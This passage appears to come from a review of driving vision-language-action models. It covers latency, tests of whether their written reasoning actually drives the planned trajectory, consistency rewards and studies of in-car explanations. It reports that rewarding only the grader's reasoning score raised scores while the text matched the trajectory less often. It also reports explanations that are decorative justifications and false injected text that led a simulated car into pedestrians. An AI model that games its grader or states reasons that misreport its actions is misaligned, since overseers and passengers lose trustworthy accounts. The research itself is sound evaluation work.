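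Without the reasoning, the total latency is 29 milliseconds. Each token adds about 1.75 milliseconds, so doubling the explanation from 40 to 80 tokens would raise the total to about 169 milliseconds, well above the usual target of 100. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck and redesigns the model to write a single reasoning trace.

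Earlier systems were much slower. DiLu took a reported 5 to 10 seconds per decision, so in the truck scene the car might reach the truck before DiLu finished writing. Mohamud and colleagues measured an average of 5.1 seconds for a description from GPT-4o over the internet, and one request took 126 seconds. Their own model averaged 0.42 seconds because it skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant. Answering all 41 questions took 1.57 seconds.

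Memory is another limit. The 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 needs 21.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), while common consumer graphics cards have 12 to 16. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the larger Alpamayo models run in data centres as teachers, which developers use to train smaller models for cars.

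NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model with 2 billion parameters. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn an image into a trajectory on NVIDIA's in-car computer. At motorway speed, the car travels five or six metres in that time.

Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing time by writing its reasoning only when needed, so much routine driving leaves no stated reason. This makes sense on an empty road, but the model may treat a dangerous situation as routine. If it failed to respond to the truck because of this mistake, it might leave no explanation of why the car kept its speed. A decision tree follows a path through its tests for every decision, and software can record that path with almost no overhead.

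### What a high reasoning score measures

NVIDIA developed Alpamayo 2 Edge using AlpaJudge, a model that scores the quality of written reasoning. NVIDIA calibrated AlpaJudge to human judgements. One version compares the text with a reference explanation, and another needs no reference. NVIDIA uses the scores to evaluate reasoning, select training examples and reward the driving model during reinforcement learning.

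An earlier grader, used for Alpamayo-R1, received a camera image, a reference explanation and the model's text, but not the trajectory. Its score therefore could not measure whether the text matched the trajectory. The grader gave 5 points if the behaviour and causes in the text fully matched the reference, and 0 if they were unrelated or opposite.

NVIDIA separately measured whether the text matched the trajectory. Software reduced each trajectory to simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour stated in the text. The table shows the effect of different rewards on a small version of Alpamayo-R1:

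| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text matches trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for its reasoning, the grader's scores for that reasoning rose sharply, but the text matched the car's planned trajectory less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the trajectory corrected this without lowering the scores.

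Even a perfect match would not show that the text influenced the trajectory. Suppose two models both write "slow truck ahead, left lane occupied, slowing down" and both brake. One model's action expert uses the sentence, while the other's brakes based on the images alone. AlpaJudge should score the identical texts the same, and both models would pass the matching test. Tang and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that correctly reflects the scene from reasoning that the action relies on.

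Companies may use a driving model's stated reasons as evidence. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes the commercial bet that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend. NVIDIA also recommends using the stated reasoning to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or trajectory generation.

The text can help with that diagnosis, but engineers should be careful about what they infer from it. If it states that the left lane is occupied and the car pulls out anyway, the trajectory contradicts the text. If it doesn't mention the faster car, the model may have failed to detect that car, or may have detected it and left it out of a short explanation. The action expert receives the images directly, so it could even have responded to a car that the text doesn't mention.

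## Testing whether the stated reason produced the manoeuvre

A driving model can produce text that matches its trajectory but did not influence it. Tang and colleagues consider this after-the-fact justification the main risk of models that describe the scene in words. Researchers test for it by changing the text or the scene and checking whether the trajectory changes too.

### Editing the text

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues applied counterfactual tests to four driving VLAs. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, pass images and text to the network that plans the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its trajectory as one sequence of tokens. ORION answers questions about the scene, but its planner receives a compressed internal summary instead of the written answers.

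The test works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a recorded scene and outputs a trajectory.
2. Software edits the reasoning and has the model generate the trajectory again. The images, the car's past motion and the random seed stay the same.
3. The software measures how far the path moved, using the average displacement error (ADE) between the two trajectories.
4. It does the same with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and subtracts the result.
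5. It blanks the camera images, measures how far the path moves, and uses that distance as a scale.

As a formula:

relative effect = [*d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase)] / *d*(blank cameras)

Here *d* is the distance between the new path and the model's original path, so a large value does not mean worse driving. The test includes a paraphrase because a model may react to any change of wording. Blanking the cameras shows how strongly the same model reacts to losing its view of the road.

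In one kind of edit, a language model rewrites the decision as its opposite. For example, a sentence about nudging left around a truck blocking the right side becomes one about nudging right around a truck blocking the left. These rewrites moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the relative effect is 0.639 / 3.28, or 19%.

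The table gives the relative effect of all five edits. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of recorded drives.

| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated by a template | Decision reversed by a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
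| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds consistently to what the text means. AutoVLA responds more strongly to missing text than to false text. For ORION, reversing the decision has no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1 responds to a rewritten decision but hardly at all to a negated one, so its response depends on how the reversal is worded.

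When the software deleted Alpamayo-1.5's text, the path moved no further than it did after a harmless paraphrase. This zero matters as much as the 19%. A false sentence can pull the model off its path, but in most scenes it would apparently have chosen much the same path with no text at all. Reversing the stated decision tests whether the text can influence the car, while deleting the text tests whether the car would have acted the same way without its stated reason.

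The 19% also depends on how much movement each edit called for, so it does not measure the share of the decision that comes from the text. Suppose an edit in the truck scene changes "slow down" to "keep speed", and the model follows it fully. Without braking at 0.3 metres per second squared, the car would be 6.1 metres further on after 6.4 seconds, and the two paths would differ by about 2 metres on average. If the edit instead changes a half-metre nudge to the left into a half-metre nudge to the right, following it fully moves the path by a metre at most. A low percentage may therefore mean that the text had little effect on the model or that the edit called for only a small change. Dividing the measured movement by the movement each edit called for would be more informative. ADE also has no direction, so a path that moved 0.6 metres did not necessarily move in the direction the new text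 described.

### Removing the object that the text blames

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene by erasing objects that a model's reasoning had named as relevant to its decision. Software located each object in every camera image, and an image editor removed it along with its shadow and reflections. The model then generated new reasoning and a new trajectory. The researchers prepared edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

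The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models do not just produce stock explanations. But the new trajectory did not always match the new decision. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision was to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, the stated decision was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the trajectory stayed almost the same. The researchers found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not report how often they occur.

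Object removal alone also can't show that the written explanation determines the car's path. If erasing a truck from the images changes both the explanation and the path, the explanation may have changed the path, or the edited images may have changed both. An unchanged path is ambiguous too, because erasing the truck may reveal a slow car in front of it that the self-driving car would also have to brake for.

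### Whether the path goes the stated way

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no edits. They took the scenes in which a model's text output described a planned move to the left or right and recorded the side on which its trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance.

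These results are compatible with those from the text edits, although they seem to reverse the ranking. AutoVLA's path matches its text far more often but is less sensitive to the text's meaning. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and if that instruction and the images determine both the text and the path, the two will agree even if the text has no influence on the path.

The side a path ends on is a poor measure of small movements. A car that nudges left around a rubbish bin and returns to the centre of its lane within 6.4 seconds ends on neither side. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many of them were turns. For Alpamayo-1.5 the difference was 0.01 metres, which could mean that the direction it states is unrelated to its path or that its nudges were over by the end of the path.

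A test based on the path's endpoint can also fail on curved roads, by counting a manoeuvre that matches the stated plan as a contradiction. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 generated a plan to nudge left around a bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane bent to the right. Measured from the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as stated.

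Yu and colleagues had people compare Alpamayo-1.5's texts with its trajectories, using video and a view from above. They excluded 50 of the 150 texts as unreliable, mostly because the text claimed something the images did not support. In 74 of the remaining 100, the trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre. This figure can't replace the 71 in 155, because the sample was different and included decisions such as stopping or keeping a distance. But it makes it unlikely that the model's texts and trajectories are as unrelated as the endpoint test suggests. Settling the question for left and right would require measuring sideways movement relative to the lane over the whole path.

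The remaining mismatches can be serious. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

### Putting false text into a simulated drive

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the direction of the text's influence and let its effects build up during a drive. They ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator and replaced each model's reasoning with text of their own. To check the method, they first reinserted each model's own text, which changed nothing.

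On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. Text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to speed up lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These shifts are small, but a car replans many times a minute. When the researchers repeated the false report of a stopped car at every step of a closed-loop test, the car had covered 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds. An open-loop figure such as the 0.639 metres above may therefore understate how much the text can affect a whole drive.

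When there was a real obstacle ahead, the researchers kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. With its own text, the model stopped every time. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it dominates the view.

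ORION's reaction to text depended little on what the text meant. A passage that the model had written before braking shortened its planned path in 81.9% of steps. The same passage with its words in random order did so in 81.4%. The word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened the path in 90.4% of steps, and by almost twice as much. Among the texts that the researchers wrote themselves, only the instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

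Yet ORION's unedited text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, so an investigator who relied on agreement alone would have trusted the wrong model. Close to a crossing pedestrian, the agreement was 92% for ORION and 47% for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5's figure was low partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

### CausalDriveBench

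*CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, covers more models but looks at the text's influence on the path only briefly. It tests whether models know which objects matter, and sorts the objects in each scene into three groups:

- An active object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car would be moving differently. The truck is an example.
- A dormant object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, such as a car on the hard shoulder that is about to pull out.
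- A distractor is visible but irrelevant, such as a lorry beyond the central barrier.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these objects, including some about what would have happened if something had been different. The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. Answers that the software could not read counted as wrong, so a score below chance may partly reflect unreadable answers rather than poor understanding.

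Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's share of correct causal answers and its trajectory error was only about −0.1. With so few models, the 95% range runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a substantial link is still possible. The correlation also compares models with one another and does not measure whether any one of them uses its own text when driving. The correct answers describe what affected the human driver in the recording, not what affected the model.

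The benchmark also gave models a changed premise, such as a light that had turned red, and compared their new trajectories with suitable ones its researchers constructed. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5's stayed the same in 34% and changed appropriately in 17%.

Only one experiment directly tested the text's influence. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 five false rationales, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The five trajectories lay on top of one another, and the researchers called the text decorative.

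### Why the tests disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

For the same model, Manalu and colleagues found that text had a moderate influence, Nguyen and colleagues found a strong one, and *CausalDriveBench* found none. Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement.

*CausalDriveBench* used a single scene for this experiment and judged the result by eye from plotted paths. A shift of 0.4 metres, like those Nguyen and colleagues measured over two seconds, would be hard to see on a plot of a 25-metre path. The scene also had an open junction and a visible green light, so the images clearly contradicted the false text. Alpamayo-1.5 ignored false text saying the road was clear when a stopped car filled its lane, apparently for the same reason.

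Nguyen and colleagues probably overestimate how much the text influences the driving. Alpamayo learned from real recordings, so CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to it, and it may rely more on the text as a result. On one empty suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 hallucinated speed bumps and animals, got stuck, and failed to finish in any of four attempts. When the researchers supplied text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. They describe their figures as upper bounds, but expect the direction of the effects to hold on real roads.

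In the *CausalDriveBench* experiment, the false rationales had no effect even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion, which left the text as the only information about the scene. This is puzzling because a model that relied mainly on its cameras should then have used the text. The inserted text may not have reached the trajectory network in a usable form, although nothing in the published results confirms this.

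The figures from Manalu and colleagues deserve the most weight because they come from many real scenes of the kind the model was built for. They suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's text has a real but limited influence on its path. Both editing studies found a weaker influence in Alpamayo-R1, and both found that ORION responds more to the presence or form of its text than to its meaning. Results for one driving VLA are therefore weak evidence about another, even within one company's product line.

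### Rewarding consistency between steps

During training, developers can try to strengthen the link between the stated reason and the manoeuvre. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

Researchers found signs of a gap between the stated reasoning and the trajectories in the Alpamayo models. A person compared the reasoning from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

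Foutter and colleagues split the path from scene to action into steps. The model observes the scene (*o*), describes it (*z*₁), justifies a move (*z*₂), names the move (*z*₃) and outputs a trajectory (*a*). For each of five pairs of steps, a checker decides whether the later step fits the earlier one, and *R* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for the whole chain is the product:

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) × *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) × *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) × *R*(*z*₃, *a*) × *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

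In the truck scene, the model might correctly describe the truck and the faster car, write that there is no room to pass, and name the move "follow the vehicle ahead". If the trajectory then pulls out, it fits neither the named move nor the justification, so *F* = 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. The last pair checks for a trajectory that fits the name of the move but not the reason for it.

A faithful model, in their sense, produces each step from the one before it. If the checker makes no mistakes, each step such a model writes should fit the previous one, so a score of 1 is necessary for faithfulness. It is not sufficient, because a model can write a perfectly consistent chain and still compute the trajectory directly from the images.

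Even the claim that consistency is necessary assumes that a model which uses its text follows the text's ordinary meaning. ORION braked when told to accelerate, so its text influenced the path, but the model would have failed a consistency check.

The product is too strict and takes too much computation to use in training, since it requires a correct verdict on every pair. So Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent. They add the logarithms of the five probabilities to a reward for accurate trajectories. If all five are 0.95, the sum is −0.26. If one falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.5, so a single inconsistent pair sharply lowers the reward.

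The table shows the results on about 20,000 recordings from Germany. The models had trained on recordings from the United States.

| Training | All five pairs consistent | ADE from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for matching reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Rewards for accurate trajectories and consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

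The consistency reward raised the share of fully consistent chains by 18 points compared with rewarding accuracy alone, but slightly lowered accuracy. Google's model Gemini judged the consistency in this table, and Pinocchio had been trained on Gemini's verdicts, so the new model was in effect trained to satisfy the model that evaluated it. In a check on 100 chains, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of verdicts, depending on the pair.

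Foutter and colleagues then used image editing to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

Closer coupling also has drawbacks. If the car acts on its text, a false sentence becomes a driving error, as the simulated collisions with pedestrians show. Another possible drawback is weaker causal reasoning. In *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 34 percentage points fewer causal questions correctly than Cosmos-Reason-2, a model from the family it was built on. The paper suggests that the reward for matching text to trajectory may be responsible, because it may teach a model to write only explanations that suit familiar driving. OpenREAD,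 whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the trajectory, scored only 2 points below its own base model. The comparison covers three models with different training, and nobody retrained one with a different reward, so this explanation is still a hypothesis to be tested.

Software can also compare the text with the trajectory during the drive and raise an alarm when they disagree.

### Letting stated facts veto a path

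Training can make a model more likely to act on its text, but cannot guarantee that it will. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) guarantees this for part of the decision by placing a written rule between the text and the path. The guarantee comes from the structure of the software, as it does when a concept layer determines the planner's choice.

Their planner, Drive-JEPA, is an existing end-to-end network that proposes 32 paths for the next four seconds and scores them. A separate vision-language model fills in a fact sheet about the scene, with entries such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, and the positions and speeds of other road users. The rule then rejects any path that breaks one of five conditions:

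- The car stays within the stated free width of the road, with a tolerance of half a metre.
- It keeps at least half a metre from every stated road user, assuming that each continues at its stated velocity.
- It does not enter an oncoming lane.
- It stops before the line at a red light.
- It goes no more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance ahead.

The car follows the path that the planner scored highest in *S*(*F*), the set of paths that meet all five conditions given the fact sheet *F*. If no path meets all five, the car follows the planner's first choice.

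Suppose the planner ranks pulling out past the truck first and slowing down second. The fact sheet lists the faster car on the left, which at its stated speed would come within 0.2 metres of the planned path. The rule rejects that path, so the autonomous car slows down. An investigator can see which fact changed the decision and compare that fact with other evidence.

Jain and colleagues tested the rule on navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes with a maximum score of 100, where the planner scored 41.2 alone and 43.6 with the fact check, a gain of 2.4 points. But the fact check acts mostly when the planner's first choice looks doubtful, and in those scenes any other path might be better. The researchers therefore added a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without consulting the facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1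 to +4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing.

With exact facts from maps and human annotations, the margin over the corresponding control was 3.6 points (interval 1.7 to 5.6). Correct facts can therefore improve the driving, and the weak point is probably the model that states them. On real images, it missed about a third of the red lights. In one in five scenes where the car had to stop, it described the way ahead as clear. The fact check changed the path in 1,221 scenes, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. However, further training made several kinds of fact more accurate without improving the vetoes, and it reduced the gain from 2.4 points to 1.2.

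The researchers also gave the same facts to two learned components that help choose the path. One changed its choice in more than a third of the scenes when the facts were missing, so it was clearly using them. The facts did not detectably improve driving with either component. Both were weak designs that scored below the original planner. A better design might still benefit from the facts, but it would not show which fact had changed its choice.

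A stronger version of the system, with added components that don't take facts as input, scored 51.8 on navhard. There, the researchers used only the limit on free distance, which raised the score by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. On navtest, a benchmark of mostly ordinary scenes, the limit lowered the score by 2.0 points. It helped in the 3% of scenes where the original planner made a serious error, but it hurt performance in the others, often by shortening a path that was already safe.

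The veto is a faithful explanation whenever it acts, even if the fact behind it is false. Like a shield, it explains only its own interventions, so a red light that the model missed does not appear in the record of vetoes. A hazard with no entry on the fact sheet, such as a loose mattress on the truck, cannot trigger a veto either, even if the vision-language model detects it.

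## Testing whether explanations help drivers and passengers

A faithful explanation can still be useless if a passenger does not understand it or a driver has no time to act on it. Researchers therefore test explanations on people. Many ask participants how much they trust the car or how comfortable they feel, while others ask them to predict what the car will do next or record whether drivers take over when they should. The same explanation can improve one of these results and make another worse.

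Misplaced trust is most dangerous in partially automated cars, where drivers have to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. Robotaxi passengers don't have to do either, so it is more reasonable for explanations to aim at reassuring them.

### Trust that matches the car's reliability

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the car can actually do. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) links too much trust to the misuse of unreliable systems, and too little to the disuse of reliable ones. For a supervising driver, every decision the car makes has one of four outcomes:

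| | Driver leaves the car alone | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Car is right: it stays behind the truck | Correct reliance | Needless takeover |
| Car is wrong: it pulls out in front of the faster car | Missed error | Correct takeover |

Suppose a driver supervises 100 decisions, and the car gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The driver does this once without explanations, once with a display that always gives a fluent, reassuring reason, and once with a display that exposes most of the car's errors. Here are some invented results:

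| Outcome | No explanation | Reassuring display | Revealing display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reliance | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Needless takeover | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct takeover | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Missed error | 2 | 7 | 1 |

With the reassuring display, the driver leaves the car alone 92 times instead of 72, and would probably report more trust. The number of correct responses also rises, from 78 to 88. But the driver now misses seven of the car's ten errors instead of two. If a missed error counts as much as 20 needless takeovers, the driver's mistakes add up to 145 instead of 60. With the revealing display they add up to only 25, although the driver relies on the car less than with the reassuring one.

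Researchers who measured only trust would therefore probably choose the most dangerous of the three. Reported trust is also easy to raise. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of visualising a critical situation. All of them increased trust and perceived safety compared with no visualisation, with hardly any significant differences between them.

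### What the car should say

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages, while a fourth group heard nothing:

- "Car is braking" (how the car is acting)
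- "Obstacle ahead" (why)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that the first message alone made drivers passive by leading them to think the car was in charge. Since the car controlled only the brakes, a passive driver could drift out of the lane.

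This is weak evidence for such a specific conclusion. Each group had 16 students, and the messages made a significant difference on only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 6% of the time.

The students accepted the car more readily when it gave a reason. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers anxious, which they attribute to information overload, but they did not measure workload. Their scores are also hard to interpret. Higher scores are supposed to mean more positive feelings, but the combined message, which they describe as the least positive, scored higher than the messages they describe as the most positive.

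Overload is still a reasonable concern. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the combined message takes almost three seconds, so the car would start braking before the voice had finished. In four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* also found that too much information overwhelmed drivers. In a simulator study of 39 drivers, Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers preferred more information but that it might slow their response to hazards. Designers who rely only on drivers' preferences may therefore choose the wrong display.

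Passengers have more attention to spare than drivers. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passenger's view. Showing what the vehicle had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situational awareness without adding mental burden, even when the display gave no reasons for the vehicle's actions.

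The on-road setting makes this result more convincing than one from a video. But a human driver played the part of the self-driving system, as Kenny and colleagues point out, so the study could not test whether passengers understood a real planner's decisions.

Together, these results favour a short reason for a busy driver and a picture of what the car has detected for a passenger.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

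*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself throughout. Each person took four drives, each with three unexpected events, such as an approaching police vehicle. In one drive, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance, and in another, within a second afterwards. In a third, the car gave no explanation, and in another it explained what it intended to do and asked for permission.

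People trusted the car most when it explained itself in advance. Average trust across the two drives with early and late explanations was not significantly higher than in the silent drive, so there was no evidence that explanations help regardless of when they are given. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the four drives. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, which is unsurprising because the participants weren't driving. People considered the car less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it announced its decision.

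However, each kind of explanation was tested with different unexpected events. For example, the early explanations covered an oversized vehicle ahead, and the late ones covered a truck that stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to the events rather than the timing. The car also acted reasonably every time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have trusted an early announcement of a bad manoeuvre as much.

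A seven-second warning would be difficult for many real planners. Alpamayo's trajectories cover 6.4 seconds, so the car would have to announce a lane change before it appeared in the plan. In the truck scene, the faster car might speed up in the meantime. The self-driving car would then have to either carry out an outdated plan or make its explanation false. A later explanation avoids this problem and can still be informative. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations after a request to take over did not significantly increase trust but did improve people's reported understanding.

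People do not want an explanation for everything. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how necessary an explanation seemed for 1,103 driving clips and studied how the need varies with the situation and the type of driver. According to the review in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), people prefer explanations in risky moments to constant explanations. Kim and colleagues found in their on-road study that an estimate of traffic risk could control when explanations appear, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed. In a follow-up, *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues provide a dataset for assessing when passengers want explanations.

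A car that stays silent on an empty road spares people needless messages, but it usually estimates risk from its own perception. If it has not detected a faster vehicle on its left, it will rate a lane change as safe and stay silent, and a driver who has learned that silence means safety will be less likely to look. A small permanent display of detected objects could reduce this danger while leaving spoken messages for risky moments.

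Passengers can also ask for an explanation. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), participants saw six driving scenarios, including two crashes and two near-crashes, and asked questions of what seemed to be the car. A hidden researcher answered using notes that people had written about each scene. If the notes didn't contain an answer, the researcher admitted not knowing. A language model answering passengers in a real car would need a similar limit.

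### Vague or specific

A specific explanation can expose perception errors that a vague one hides. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 39 people who took three virtual-reality drives of about four minutes each. On one drive, the spoken explanations called every pedestrian a "road user", every other moving road user a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". The other two drives used specific words. Errors, such as calling a car a van, appeared in 1 of 22 explanations on one of these drives and in 12 of 24 on the other.

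The errors never affected the driving, which was safe and lawful throughout. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale and how often people pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
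| Specific, many errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Vague explanations concealed every error, but they did not make people feel significantly safer than specific ones did. They did produce less anxiety and fewer button presses than specific explanations with many errors. They therefore have some appeal when the car's perception is poor and the only aim is to keep passengers calm, although several people found them unintelligible.

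The same vague wording hides evidence of perception errors from a supervising driver. One participant said that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, but the researchers had chosen those words to hide what it misunderstood. A driver who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian learns that the perception system has made a mistake, and may watch the system more closely. The study does not show whether drivers would use this information well, because participants could not take over.

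A car could match its wording to its confidence, saying "cyclist" when its confidence is high and "something ahead" when it is low. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's capabilities. This would work only if the car's confidence were reliable, since a confident mistake would still produce the wrong word.

### When the explanation is wrong

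The largest of these experiments, *What did my car say?*, examined errors in the car's stated actions and reasons. Its 232 participants watched videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian in the road or an object falling from the vehicle ahead. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions with identical driving. In the first version, the explanation was correct. In the second, the car stated its action correctly but gave the wrong reason, for example by saying it was braking for a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, it also got the action wrong, for example by saying it was merging right.

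| Average response | All correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

When the car drove perfectly and described its action correctly but gave a wrong reason for it, confidence in the driving fell by about 1.5 points. When the car also described the action incorrectly, confidence fell by another 0.8 points. It fell further if the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

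Whether people were wrong to lose confidence depends on where the error arose. If the explanation faithfully reports what the planner received, calling a pedestrian a cyclist reveals a perception error, and it is sensible to trust the car less because cyclists and pedestrians move differently and the error could matter next time. If a separate caption generator chose the wrong word while the planner correctly responded to a pedestrian, the driving deserves as much trust as before. Passengers cannot tell these cases apart, so they may lose trust in a car that drives well because of errors in its captions.

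The researchers wrote all the explanations. The experiment shows that wrong explanations are worse than correct ones, but not whether correct ones are better than no explanation, because every video included one. People also compared three versions of the same event, which may have made the errors easier to notice than they would be during a single ride.

### When the car has missed a hazard

Most of these studies used cars that drove well, but a supervising driver needs explanations most when the car is about to fail. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested failures in which a partially automated car misses a hazard or plans a path into it and gives no warning. Their 48 participants sat in a simulator and could take over. Each participant met six failures, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. A quarter of the participants had no extra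 information, and the rest had one of three displays projected onto their view of the road:

- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a line showing the path it planned for the next three to five seconds
- both

The driver had to notice when the display conflicted with the real road, because the displays contained no alarm. For example, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the planned path might run through the pedestrian.

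A faithful explanation can help even when it is false about the world. In the truck scene, a planner that has no data about the faster car might faithfully report "changing lane, left lane clear". A driver who can see that car learns that the planner is wrong and that it is about to change lanes.

Showing detected objects improved the drivers' awareness of the situation most, while showing the planned path increased their trust most, so measuring only trust would have favored the planned path. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. However, the drivers rated their own awareness, and people who pay more attention may both report more awareness and take over better regardless of the display.

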